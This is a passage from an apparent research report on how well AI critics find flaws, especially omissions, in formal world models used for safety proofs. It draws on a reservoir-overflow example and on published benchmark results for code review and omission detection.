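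Researchers can also easily ask experts to judge something other than correctness. In Li and colleagues' study, three doctoral students with expertise in statistics compared critiques for how transparent, useful and specific they were. Their preferences show how the critiques read, but a clear and specific critique can still be false. The evidence that the critiques were correct came from the artificial datasets.

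Monitoring after deployment is the weakest substitute for judging a criticism in advance, because the evidence comes slowly and only once the system is running. If flaw (c) raises the yearly risk of overflow to 0.002, the reservoir still has a 98% chance of not overflowing in its first ten years, so the operator would see much the same record whether the critic was right or wrong.

A monitor is more useful if it tracks the model's assumptions. It could record power failures during ordinary storms, or how often debris partly blocks the gate, as evidence for a later review. But someone has to suspect that debris matters before installing a sensor for it. Monitoring also gives developers little to train a critic with, since they can't wait decades to learn whether to reward an objection.

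### Whether good enough world models are possible

Critics can help find a good world model only if one exists, and sceptics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that one does for the threats that matter most. They argue that there is no complete set of symbolic rules for predicting what will happen in biology or society. Even with such rules, a model would need detailed data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a human body, and this data is mostly unavailable. They also point out that self-driving cars still come without a proof that they won't crash, despite huge investment.

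Their main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. They argue that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, we would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. Proving a chatbot harmless is even harder, because the harm from a false answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Supporters reply that a safety proof doesn't need an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A computer could check each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, without simulating a body. The check would err on the side of safety, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

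This reply makes the problem much smaller, but it adds the assumption that harm requires a virus to enter cells in this way. The proposed check does not cover another route the sceptics had mentioned, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A critic who raised this point would be reporting an error of omission, and one worked-out case would be enough to show the critic was right. So a simple, cautious model can be easier to criticise than a detailed simulation, even if the simple model is not correct.

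Supporters also want modellers to state uncertainty explicitly. Suppose the reservoir's modeller doesn't know how often severe storms cut the power, and allows any probability from 0.001 to 0.2. The highest risk of overflow is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year, and the proof fails, as it should. The operator could respond by installing a backup generator. Stating uncertainty works well when the modeller knows she is uncertain, but it doesn't help if she never thought of debris. If she widens every range to be safe, the model may no longer be able to prove anything.

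The supporters' other main reply is to restrict the approach to narrow, well-understood areas, leaving out problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Some sceptics find this frustrating because supporters cite these areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of very capable AI in general to argue that it is important. Supporters answer that many narrow applications could together provide a lot of protection, especially for critical infrastructure.

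The sceptics have the stronger argument about society in general, and the supporters largely concede this. For well-understood physical systems, the lack of complete rules is a weaker objection, because a cautious bound can be enough. The reservoir is close to the best case for the supporters, because the physics is familiar, the gate can be tested, and records exist from other dams. Even so, the proof depends on how often severe storms cut the power, which the reservoir's own records can't establish.

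## Errors of omission

A critic can question an assumption written into the reservoir model, but the model has no line about debris to question. Some omissions make a safety proof worthless, while others only make it harder to complete. Tests suggest that AI critics are much worse at finding what is missing from a text than what is wrong in it.

### Five kinds of omission

| What is missing | Example from the reservoir |
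|---|---|
| A variable | The depth of silt in the outlet, which reduces how fast the gate releases water |
| An event | Debris jams the gate, as in flaw (b) |
| A coupling | Severe storms cut the power, as in flaw (c) |
| A precondition | The gate opens only if someone has removed the maintenance lock |
| A safety property | A limit on how fast the river below the dam may rise |

The kinds overlap, since a modeller could represent debris as an event or as a variable for how blocked the gate is. The last row is a gap in the safety specification. Even if the world model describes the river perfectly and the proof is correct, the proof doesn't cover the safety of the people on the banks, because the specification leaves them out.

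Omissions also differ in how much the available documents help a critic find them. If the operator's log records that debris jammed the gate, the critic can compare the log with the model. If the log only records that a crew cleared the intake after two storms, the critic has to work out why that matters. If no document mentions debris, the critic has to know about it from elsewhere and think of it unprompted.

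Every useful model also leaves out nearly all details, such as the colour of the gate. An omission is a fault only if adding the missing item could change whether the specification holds, so a critic has to show both that something is missing and that it matters.

### Which omissions invalidate a proof

Let R be the set of all histories that the real reservoir can produce under its controller, and M the set that the model allows. A verifier shows that every history in M is safe. If M contains all of R, the real reservoir is safe too:

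R ⊆ M and M ⊆ Safe, so R ⊆ Safe

A model with R ⊆ M is an over-approximation. It allows every history that can happen, and may also allow some that never do. When the model contains probabilities, the equivalent condition is that its set of probability distributions includes the true one.

Leaving out a failure removes histories from M. If debris is left out, M lacks the history in which a severe storm arrives, the gate jams and the reservoir overflows. The verifier then returns a risk of 0.00001 a year, but the true risk is about 0.00051.

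Leaving out a constraint on the environment has the opposite effect. Suppose a second dam upstream holds back half of all severe floods, and the modeller forgets it, so the model includes floods that never reach the reservoir. The verifier still returns 0.00001, and the guarantee holds because the true risk is only 0.000005. If the extra floods had made the proof fail, the verifier could have returned one of them as a counterexample, and an engineer might have recognised it as impossible. A forgotten failure produces no counterexample because the proof passes.

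For the controller's own actions, the safe direction is reversed. A guarantee often has the form "whatever the environment does, the controller has a safe response":

∀w ∈ W ∃a ∈ A: the outcome of w and a is safe

Here W is the set of things the environment can do, and A is the set of actions available to the controller. Adding to W makes the statement harder to prove, but adding to A makes it easier. A conservative model therefore has to include too much in W and too little in A.

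Suppose engineers correct flaws (b) and (c). The gate now fails in about 24% of severe storms, so the risk of overflow is 0.0024 a year. To reduce it, the operator installs a hand-operated valve that can release enough water by itself. The model lets a crew open the valve whenever the gate fails, so the verifier returns a risk of zero. But the modeller has left out a precondition, which is that the crew must be able to reach the dam, and the only road floods in 30% of severe storms. If the road is no more likely to flood when the gate has failed, the true risk is

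0.0024 × 0.3 = 0.00072

or about seven times the limit. If the modeller had forgotten the valve altogether, the proof would have failed and the operator would have lost some time.

The effect of a gap in the model also depends on the modelling language. In the planning language PDDL, anything an action's description doesn't mention stays the same. The reservoir model similarly treats storms and power failures as independent because nobody linked them. A more cautious language would allow any relationship the modeller hasn't ruled out. If a severe storm lasts a day, such storms take up about one day in 36,500, so the power could fail during every one without pushing the average failure probability above 0.001. The verifier would then return a risk of 0.01 a year, and the proof would fail until someone supplied evidence about power failures during storms.

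Cautious defaults like this make some dangerous omissions harmless. They work when the model omits a coupling between things it already includes, but they can't add something it doesn't represent at all, such as debris.

### Finding deleted lines

The simplest way to test whether AI models notice omissions is to give them the complete text as well. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines, a task that a short conventional program can do perfectly. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub.

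The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 0.71. No model scored above 0.40 on the code changes. When the team inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines, the three models it tested scored about 0.995 on poems and at least 0.86 on code. That comparison probably exaggerates how much easier insertions are to spot than omissions, since a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a code change much more than a typical coding error does.

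Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on different parts of their input. A deleted line leaves the model nothing to attend to. When the team marked each place where a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This fits the explanation, but the markers also show where to look, which would help any reader.

Later scores on AbsenceBench are clearly higher for poems. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about reproducing AI evaluations, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.99 on poems, compared with 0.87 for the best model in the original test. It scored 1.00 on number sequences, where the best earlier score was already 0.96. Part of the gain came from splitting the work into chunks and rerunning the faulty ones, which raised the score over all tasks from 0.59 or 0.71 on the first full run, depending on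 the prompt, to above 0.9. The model still scored only 0.23 or 0.45 on code changes. It found at least 93% of the deleted lines but listed 13 or 26 lines per document, when fewer than four were missing on average. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* has no newer models at the top.

Simple deletions are therefore becoming less of a problem, and a developer with two drafts of a world model can find them with an ordinary comparison program anyway. But a critic checking whether a model has left out something like debris has no complete version to compare it with.

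### Finding missing words in a list

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested reviewers that had to think of the missing items themselves. Each reviewer saw a list of English words with a given meaning. Some lists were complete according to WordNet, a database of word meanings. Others had two wrong words added, and others had two correct words removed. The reviewer could propose additions and removals.

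Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, caught 71% of the planted additions but only 10% of the planted omissions. The 14-billion-parameter version caught 86% of the additions and 15% of the omissions. The 72-billion-parameter version caught 38% of the omissions, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for each complete list, compared with about one for the smaller models.

The team then tested GPT-5.1 on the same task and on one with an exact answer. In the second task, the reviewer saw 15 words, a rule such as "has at least eight letters", and a proposed list of the words that satisfy it. To find an omission, the reviewer only had to check the 15 words again.

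| Planted error | Found | Same kind of edit proposed for correct lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, exact rule | 94% | 64% | 0.30 |
| Omission, exact rule | 64% | 54% | 0.09 |
| Addition, word meanings | 86% | 65% | 0.20 |
| Omission, word meanings | 57% | 84% | −0.27 |

The last column subtracts false alarms from detections. On the exact task, the difference for omissions is too small to distinguish from zero. This measure is rather harsh, because any unnecessary edit to a correct list counts as a false alarm, while a detection requires the reviewer to name the planted word. On word meanings, some "false" additions may also be real synonyms that WordNet lacks. But even without the subtraction, reviewers detected omissions much less often than additions.

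#### Why omissions are harder to review

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by imagining a reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any word belongs on the list, but who must name the word first. Every wrong entry is already on the list, so one question exposes it. To expose an omission, the reviewer has to come up with the missing word, which is the task that the list's author failed at. If the reviewer can't ask about every possible word, they can never tell from the answers whether the list is complete or lacks a word they didn't ask about.

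There is no finite list of things that can go wrong with a river, so an audit can't certify completeness by checking each one. This limit applies to human experts as much as to AI critics. Both may still find particular omissions, but neither can be certain that their list is complete.

Reviews that only remove errors leave every omission in place. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that had produced 43,227 school test questions. Among the diagnosed errors in the answer keys, 316 were missing answers and 33 were wrong answers. Successive rounds of AI review reduced the number of wrong answers, but the number of missing answers increased. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the AI grader that diagnosed the errors repeated its "fail" verdict on such questions just 25% of the time.

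#### When the gap closes

AI models are also better at judging individual words than at listing all the words that satisfy a rule, but this gap can close. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.67 when it listed the words that satisfy an exact rule, and 0.93 when it judged words one at a time. With a modest amount of reasoning, both scores were 0.98. Small Qwen models scored 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words, but at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it.

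A reservoir modeller could use the second method for part of the job. For example, a program could check that the model includes every failure that the manufacturer's catalogue lists for each component on the parts list. It would catch a forgotten motor failure but not debris from the river, because the river isn't on the parts list.

Reasoning helped less reliably without a compact rule. When the models wrote test suites for programs, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Asking repeatedly did not fix the omissions either. Qwen models that pooled ten attempts at a list still found at most 55% of the correct words, and their own checks of the pooled words did not make the final lists reliably better than a single attempt.

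Word lists are weak evidence about how many omissions a critic would find in a world model. Spotting words with a double letter requires careful scanning but no knowledge, whereas debris is a well-known problem at dams, and a critic might raise it at once. But GPT-5.1 was given all 15 candidates, while a critic of the reservoir model is given none. The experiments support the claim that omissions are harder to find than additions, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to models of rivers.

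### Omissions that a source text would reveal

Medicine offers a more realistic test, because AI systems there draft notes from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. If AI-written world models had a similar mix of faults, a critic's recall, reweighted by type of fault, would be close to its recall on omissions.

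The team built pairs of notes that differed in one error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. An AI judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.50. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Because the judge had the complete source, these omissions are the easiest kind for a document reviewer to catch.

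More reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But scores on added and altered facts also rose, and the gap between them and the omission score widened. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes made little difference.

Changing the task helped more. An AI model first reads only the transcript, lists the important facts (about 38 per consultation), and grades how serious it would be to omit each one. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The best of the eight original judges had caught 8.3% at a similar false alarm rate.

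The separate yes-or-no questions mattered more than the list itself. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result on omissions only from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 for separate questions. This makes sense for a long document, where one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an overall impression.

A critic of the reservoir model could work the same way, by listing every fact in the dam's documents that might affect overflow, without looking at the model, and then checking the model for each one. Fox and colleagues' findings suggest that this would go wrong when the missing fact is mentioned elsewhere. In notes where it was, the single prompt caught only 7% of the omissions and the fact-by-fact rule caught none. A critic might likewise see a comment about debris in the reservoir model's maintenance schedule and conclude that the model covers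 debris, even though its gate never jams.

The other difficulty is deciding which omitted facts are relevant. When the system also flagged notes that lacked less serious facts, it caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of the complete notes, because good notes leave out minor facts. A world model leaves out a far larger share of what its documents contain, so a critic would need a good way to rank the facts by relevance. The safety specification helps, since the critic can check whether each fact could make an overflow more likely.

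Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors. The task was different, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to keep people looking for omissions even where AI critics have become better than them at finding other errors.

### Guide words from hazard analysis

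Comparing a model with its documents can't reveal a fact that the documents lack. Engineers have long faced this problem and usually respond with hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team combines each important quantity in a design with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "late". The team then asks what could cause each combination and what would follow.

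For the flow of water through the reservoir's gate, the questions might include these:

- **No flow:** what could stop the gate from releasing water? Possible answers are a power failure and a jam.
- **Less flow:** what could reduce the release rate? Silt could.
- **Flow as well as something else:** what could arrive with the water? Timber and ice could.

Applied to the inflow, "more" leads directly to flaw (d), the range that stops too low.

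Guide words turn an open question, "is anything missing?", into a few dozen narrower ones. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that narrower questions would help AI critics, and an AI critic wouldn't tire of answering 48 questions about six quantities. But guide words don't make the search complete, because answering "what could stop the gate?" still requires the critic to come up with causes that nobody has named, an ability that Chen and colleagues found to be weak. Neither study tested guide words, so a developer would have to measure how much they improve recall on world models.

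Finding couplings between causes of failure requires different questions, because the usual procedure examines one deviation at a time. If a model has 20 causes of failure, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and the critic would have to ask whether one cause in each pair makes the other more likely, or whether something else causes both. Checking every pair is tedious for a committee but feasible for an AI system, though the number of combinations rises to 1,140 for groups of three.

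A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, is well suited to finding missing preconditions. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. The analyst also asks why a correct command might have no effect. Asking this last question would reveal the flooded road. The method begins with a list of losses people want to avoid, so it can also reveal missing safety properties, provided someone thinks of the people downstream.

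An AI-assisted analysis could easily suggest hundreds of hazards, many of them irrelevant. Someone would then have to decide which are real, with as little ground truth as for any other criticism of a world model.

### Comparing independently written models

If two authors separately write models of the same reservoir, a difference between the models may show that one leaves something out. Maji (2026) tried this approach in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using AI authors and clinical trial eligibility rules, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One AI model translated the rules into a logical condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A second AI model wrote a program from the same text to decide who is eligible. The verifier then checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the condition.

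The study used 96 documents and four pairs of models. The percentages exclude documents for which one of the models produced nothing usable:

| Author of the condition | Author of the program | Agreement | One author left something out | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
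| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on about 40% of the documents, partly because the first was told to read the text literally and the second to consider its intent. With two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, agreement fell from 79% for documents with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more. Two versions of a world model with hundreds of assumptions would almost certainly differ, so comparing them would produce a list of differences to examine.

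Such a list is useful because each entry names something specific. If one reservoir model contains debris and the other doesn't, a critic doesn't have to think of debris, only judge whether it matters. But the comparison doesn't show which author is right, and Maji had no correct answers to check against.

Comparing the two formal versions also can't reveal what both AI models left out. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and the verifier accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt. The models agreed because they had the same input, and any fact missing from the list would have been missing from both results. The final version of the experiment still gave both models a fixed vocabulary of variables. The system reported attempts to use other variables, but neither formal version could include a concept outside the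 vocabulary.

In one case, the second author's program called the first author's condition instead of working out an answer. The verifier accepted the program, but a separate check for this shortcut caught it.

Statisticians have a way of using the overlap between two lists to estimate what both have missed. Suppose one author identifies 20 causes of gate failure, another identifies 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the authors work independently and every cause is equally easy to think of, the estimated total is

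20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two lists contain 23 different causes, which gives an estimate of about two missing from both. Neither assumption behind this estimate is safe for AI authors that have read the same textbooks. Causes that are hard for one to think of are probably hard for the other, in which case the estimate is too low.

### What each method can reach

| Missing item | Checking against documents | Guide words and similar questions | Comparing independent models |
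|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | If a document mentions it | Often, through its effect on a listed quantity | If one author included it and both could choose their own variables |
| Event | If a document records it | Yes, if the critic can name the cause | If one author thought of it |
| Coupling | If records show the events together | Only with questions about pairs | If the authors made different assumptions |
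| Precondition | If a manual states it | Yes, with questions about commands that have no effect | If one author included it |
| Safety property | If a law or licence requires it | If the analysis starts from losses | Only if the authors also write the specifications separately |

None of these methods will reliably find a cause of failure that no document mentions and no author or critic thinks of. The modeller can use over-approximation here and add an allowance for unlisted causes. The proof still passes if the gate fails for unlisted reasons in up to 0.9% of severe storms, the same limit as for debris alone.

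The allowance needs evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to identify the causes of failure. Engineers can count how often gates at similar dams have failed during storms for any reason. If the records show no failures, the 3/n bound means that roughly 330 storms would support the 0.9%. If debris jams gates in 5% of storms, records of that many storms would contain about 16 jams, which would show that the allowance is too small whether or not anyone had thought of debris. This method works only for failures that someone can count, and only if the dams and storms are similar enough to the ones in question. It doesn't help with a missing safety property, because nobody counts a harm they haven't thought to prevent.

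## Length and dependence between components

The hardware modules in Mahmud's tests had a median of 22 lines. A world model of a real dam could run to thousands, with separate components for the river, the gate, the power supply and the people who operate them. Critics tend to find a smaller share of the flaws in large programs and papers than in small ones, but size usually brings four different things with it:

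- **Total length:** how much text the critic has to read.
- **Number of faults:** how many flaws the text contains.
- **Distance:** how far apart the passages are that the critic must compare to see a flaw.
- **Irrelevant context:** how much of the material has no bearing on the flaw.

If a very long reservoir model contains one mistyped release rate right next to the correct figure from the data sheet, the error is hard to find only because the model is long. Noticing a missing link between storms and power failures requires considering separate parts of even a short model together, because storms and the power supply belong to different components.

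### Number of faults

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWR-Bench*, collected 1,000 code changes from 12 open-source Python projects. A code change is a set of edits that reviewers examine before it joins the main program. In half of the changes, human reviewers had asked for at least one substantial correction. The team ran an AI review tool, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all of them. The last two columns of the table follow from the study's figures for recall and precision:

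| Issues in the change | Number of changes | Recall | Issues reported per change | Issues correctly found per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 139 | 24% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 56 | 16% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 12% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 or more | 22 | 9% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Recall fell from 38% to 9%, but the tool found slightly more issues in the changes that had many. It reported about one and a half issues per change, however many there were. The 22 changes in the last row contained nearly eight issues each, so recall would have been only about 20% even if every report had been right. The study varies the number of faults. Most of the fall in recall comes from the tool reporting so few issues per change.

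Merging several reviews is an easy way to get a longer report, and it can raise recall. When Zeng and colleagues merged ten reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 14% to 30%. Differences in length can also distort comparisons between critics. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that in a test on 200 mathematical preprints, GPT-6 Astra reports about 15 issues per paper and other models report 2 to 7, which favours GPT-6 Astra because extra reports are not penalised.

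*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents find bugs in 20 entire programs. The agents were scored against 2,457 bugs that the programs' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. When Claude Sonnet 5 audited each program in a single session, it reported 86 bugs across all 20, and its recall (the share of the 2,457 bugs it found) was 0.6%. The team then divided the programs into 740 groups of files and gave each group its own session. Sonnet 5 reported 1,656 bugs, and its recall rose to 5.3%. Across models and settings, recall was strongly correlated with the number of bugs reported (0.94), and the best run reached 20.8%.

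If a critic finds two flaws in a large world model and stops, the developer still knows very little about how many remain. Reviewing the model in parts and asking the critic for more objections should help, but someone then has to check each objection.

### Total length

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tried to separate length from other causes of difficulty. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, includes 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

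The team used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a change affects the odds of detection while the other features stay the same. If p is the probability of finding a bug, the odds are p/(1 − p). An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the change, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds by 0.59. For example, a critic that finds 72% of the bugs in typical changes would find about 60% in changes that much larger:

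0.72/0.28 × 0.59 ≈ 1.52, and 1.52/(1 + 1.52) ≈ 0.60

Changes that mixed several kinds of edits, such as edits to program code, tests and configuration, were also harder. The size of the whole program had no significant effect, probably because the agents didn't have to open most of it.

Tests on research papers give similar evidence, though mostly from older models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors that researchers had acknowledged in 83 of their papers. The papers averaged about 13,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21% of the errors. On a subset that excluded mathematics papers and errors spanning several sections, showing the models only the page with the error raised the share they found by 8.5 percentage points for o3 and 13.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

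The way a critic reads a text may affect its accuracy more than the text's length does. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), models had to match a paper's claims with its evidence, which is a different task from finding flaws. When a Llama model handled a whole paper at once, its recall was about 0.60 on short papers and 0.40 on those over 20,000 tokens. When it took the claims one by one, recall was about 0.76 on short papers and 0.78 on long ones. Some long texts are also easy. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a family of proofs that were among the longest in its collection, yet even weaker models often handled them correctly.

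### Irrelevant context

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models 100 code changes, each in three versions. The shortest version contained the edited lines and a summary. The second added surrounding code and notes on how the parts behave, and the third also included outlines of the tests. The versions were about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens long, so the study mainly varies the kind of context rather than its length.

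With the shortest version, the models found 21–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised (the abstract gives 15–31%). All eight models scored lower with the fullest version than with the shortest, on a measure that combines recall and precision and penalises false claims. For issues that depend on surrounding code, where the additions should have helped most, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 with the first version that included that code.

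Kumar concludes that the models could not keep their attention on the edited lines. Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The program that assembled the versions left out whole files that did not fit, so the additional material may have pushed out some of the edited lines.

In the whole-program audits, Sonnet 5's recall rose from 5.3% to 7.9% when Paina and colleagues added a description of the program, a map of which functions call which, and more detailed instructions. Sonnet 5 is newer than the models in Kumar's study and could open other files itself. A critic of the reservoir model would probably benefit from a diagram of how the components connect, but perhaps not from the complete maintenance manual.

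### What human labels leave out

Many of these studies treat the flaws that people found as ground truth, which can make a critic's recall look too low. Suppose a code change has ten real flaws, and human reviewers flagged four of them. If a critic finds five of the ten, including only one of the four that reviewers flagged, its measured recall is 25% but its true recall is 50%. In Kumar's study, a correct comment that no human reviewer had made did not count toward recall. Zeng and colleagues counted such comments as false alarms.

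In a study by Paina and colleagues, AI judges confirmed 84% of the reported bugs that matched no maintainer's fix. The judges had to demonstrate each bug by running the program. A human grader agreed with them in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

But incomplete labels don't explain all of the low recall. Although the agents found many bugs that people had missed, they missed many that people cared enough to fix. They concentrated on local mistakes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of their reports and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while a missing entry in a table that directs the program to the right function made up only 0.7% of their reports and 5.1% of the fixes.

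Human labels are a particularly poor basis for studying the effect of length, because people also pay less attention to each file in a large change. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 code changes and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, 20 additional files would cut the odds to about a sixth of their original value. CRBugBench reduces this problem by including bugs that developers discovered after the change was merged. Opus 5 found 64% of these bugs and 80% of those that human reviewers had caught before the merge.

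### Distance between the parts

In CRBugBench, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the edited lines. A critic that finds 60% of the bugs not visible there would find about 80% of the visible ones. The regression also included the number of files that depend on the changed ones, but Yang, He and colleagues do not discuss its effect, so visibility is their best evidence on distance. They also tested critics on 800 changes from a large company's own programs, where the critics did up to 25.5% worse than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46% of the open-source ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance.

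A study of security flaws measures the spread of a flaw more directly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI agents 265 changes that had introduced flaws into programs such as Firefox. For each flaw, the team listed the files that a reviewer needs in order to understand it. The agents found 69.6% of the flaws that involved a single file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more. The difference remained among changes of similar size:

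| Files in the change | Recall if the flaw involves one file | Recall if the flaw involves several |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 76.5% | 55.1% (two or more files) |
| 6 or more | 59.0% | 38.6% (five or more files) |

Within each size group, recall was about 20 points lower for flaws spread over several files than for flaws confined to one. For single-file flaws, recall was also about 18 points lower in the larger changes, so length and distance both seem to matter. The comparison is observational, and flaws that span several files may be harder to find for other reasons too.

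In 68% of the misses, the agents reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring files, left a request pointing to memory that the program released when it closed the connection. All eight agents commented on the file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, and three reported a logic error. To find the flaw, the agents had to connect this short change with what another part of the program did later.

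*CR-Bench* (2026) found that agents did well on defects with recognisable patterns in the code, including some at the interfaces between components, but struggled when a defect depended on the program's environment or on code elsewhere. *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether critics notice when a paper's code does not do what the paper describes, reports lower recall on longer inputs. The distance between related passages also increases in longer inputs, so either factor may explain the drop.

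Keeping notes seems to help reviewers find errors that involve distant parts of a paper. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a reviewer that kept a running summary of the paper found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. Its recall rose only from 45.8% to 47.3% on altered mathematical symbols, which a reader can often catch without looking elsewhere in the paper.

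### Why dependence grows faster than length

As with failure causes, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A model with ten components has 45 pairs and one with a hundred has 4,950, so a critic of the larger model has ten times as much to read but 110 times as many pairs to consider. If the critic wrongly objected to just 1% of those pairs, it would raise about 50 false alarms.

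Dividing the model into parts works well for handling length, but it can make dependence between components harder to check. If a developer divides 100 components into ten groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs, so the groups cover 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The other 4,500, or 91%, never appear together in one review. A critic that reads ten components at a time would need at least 4,950/45 = 110 sessions to see every pair. A developer can put related components in the same group, but only if someone already knows they are related.

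#### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several components that a design treats as independent. Flaw (c) in the reservoir model is an example. Suppose one module gives the yearly probability of a severe storm, another gives the share of time without power, and a risk module multiplies the two. The storm module matches the rainfall records, the power module matches the operator's log, and the risk module uses the correct formula for independent events, so a critic that compares each module with its own documents will approve all three.

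The formula that holds for any two events is

P(S and F) = P(S) × P(F | S)

where S is a severe storm, F is a power failure, and P(F | S) is the probability of a power failure during a severe storm. Multiplying P(S) by P(F) is correct only if P(F | S) equals P(F). The storm module does not contain P(F | S), and neither does the power module.

More careful checking of the power module would hardly help. Severe storms are so rare that they account for only about 0.5% of the average failure probability, which is far too little to notice in the operator's log.

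Common causes also undermine backup systems. Suppose the operator installs a second power line, and each line is out of service 0.1% of the time. If the lines failed independently, both would be out with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Now let β be the share of a line's failures that have a cause affecting both lines, and q the probability that a line is out. The probability that both are out is roughly

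βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β = 0.1 and q = 0.001, this is about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure under independence. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. The second line still reduces the risk tenfold, but a model that assumed independence would predict a thousandfold reduction.

The documents may contain clues to a common cause. The storm module's notes might mention winds of 130 kilometres an hour, and the power module's notes might mention that the line runs through a forest. Neither statement is a flaw by itself. A critic that read them one after the other would probably ask about falling trees. A critic is less likely to ask if the statements are 300 pages apart, or if a different critic reads each one.

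### Types, interfaces and contracts

A supporter of formal world models can reply that dependencies are often implicit in ordinary programs, whereas a formal model can make them explicit in a form that a computer can check. Several established techniques do this.

Types label each value with its kind, so that a computer can reject attempts to mix different kinds. One flaw in the security study arose in Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in isolation. After a change, one component expected a table number from one numbering system, but another still passed a number from a different system. Giving the two kinds of number distinct types would probably have exposed the mismatch immediately, without a critic. In the reservoir model, types could keep hourly flows apart from daily ones. They would not catch flaw (c), because both numbers are probabilities, which a model may legitimately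 multiply.

Interfaces list what each component receives from the others and what it supplies. If each of 100 components receives values from at most three others, the critic has at most 300 connections to check instead of 4,950 pairs. But the interfaces list only the connections that the modeller included. In flaw (c), the connection between weather and power is missing, so the critic would skip that pair.

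Contracts go further by stating what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A component C meets the contract (A, G) if every behaviour of C that satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. Suppose C₁ supplies values to C₂. The connection is sound if

G₁ ⇒ A₂

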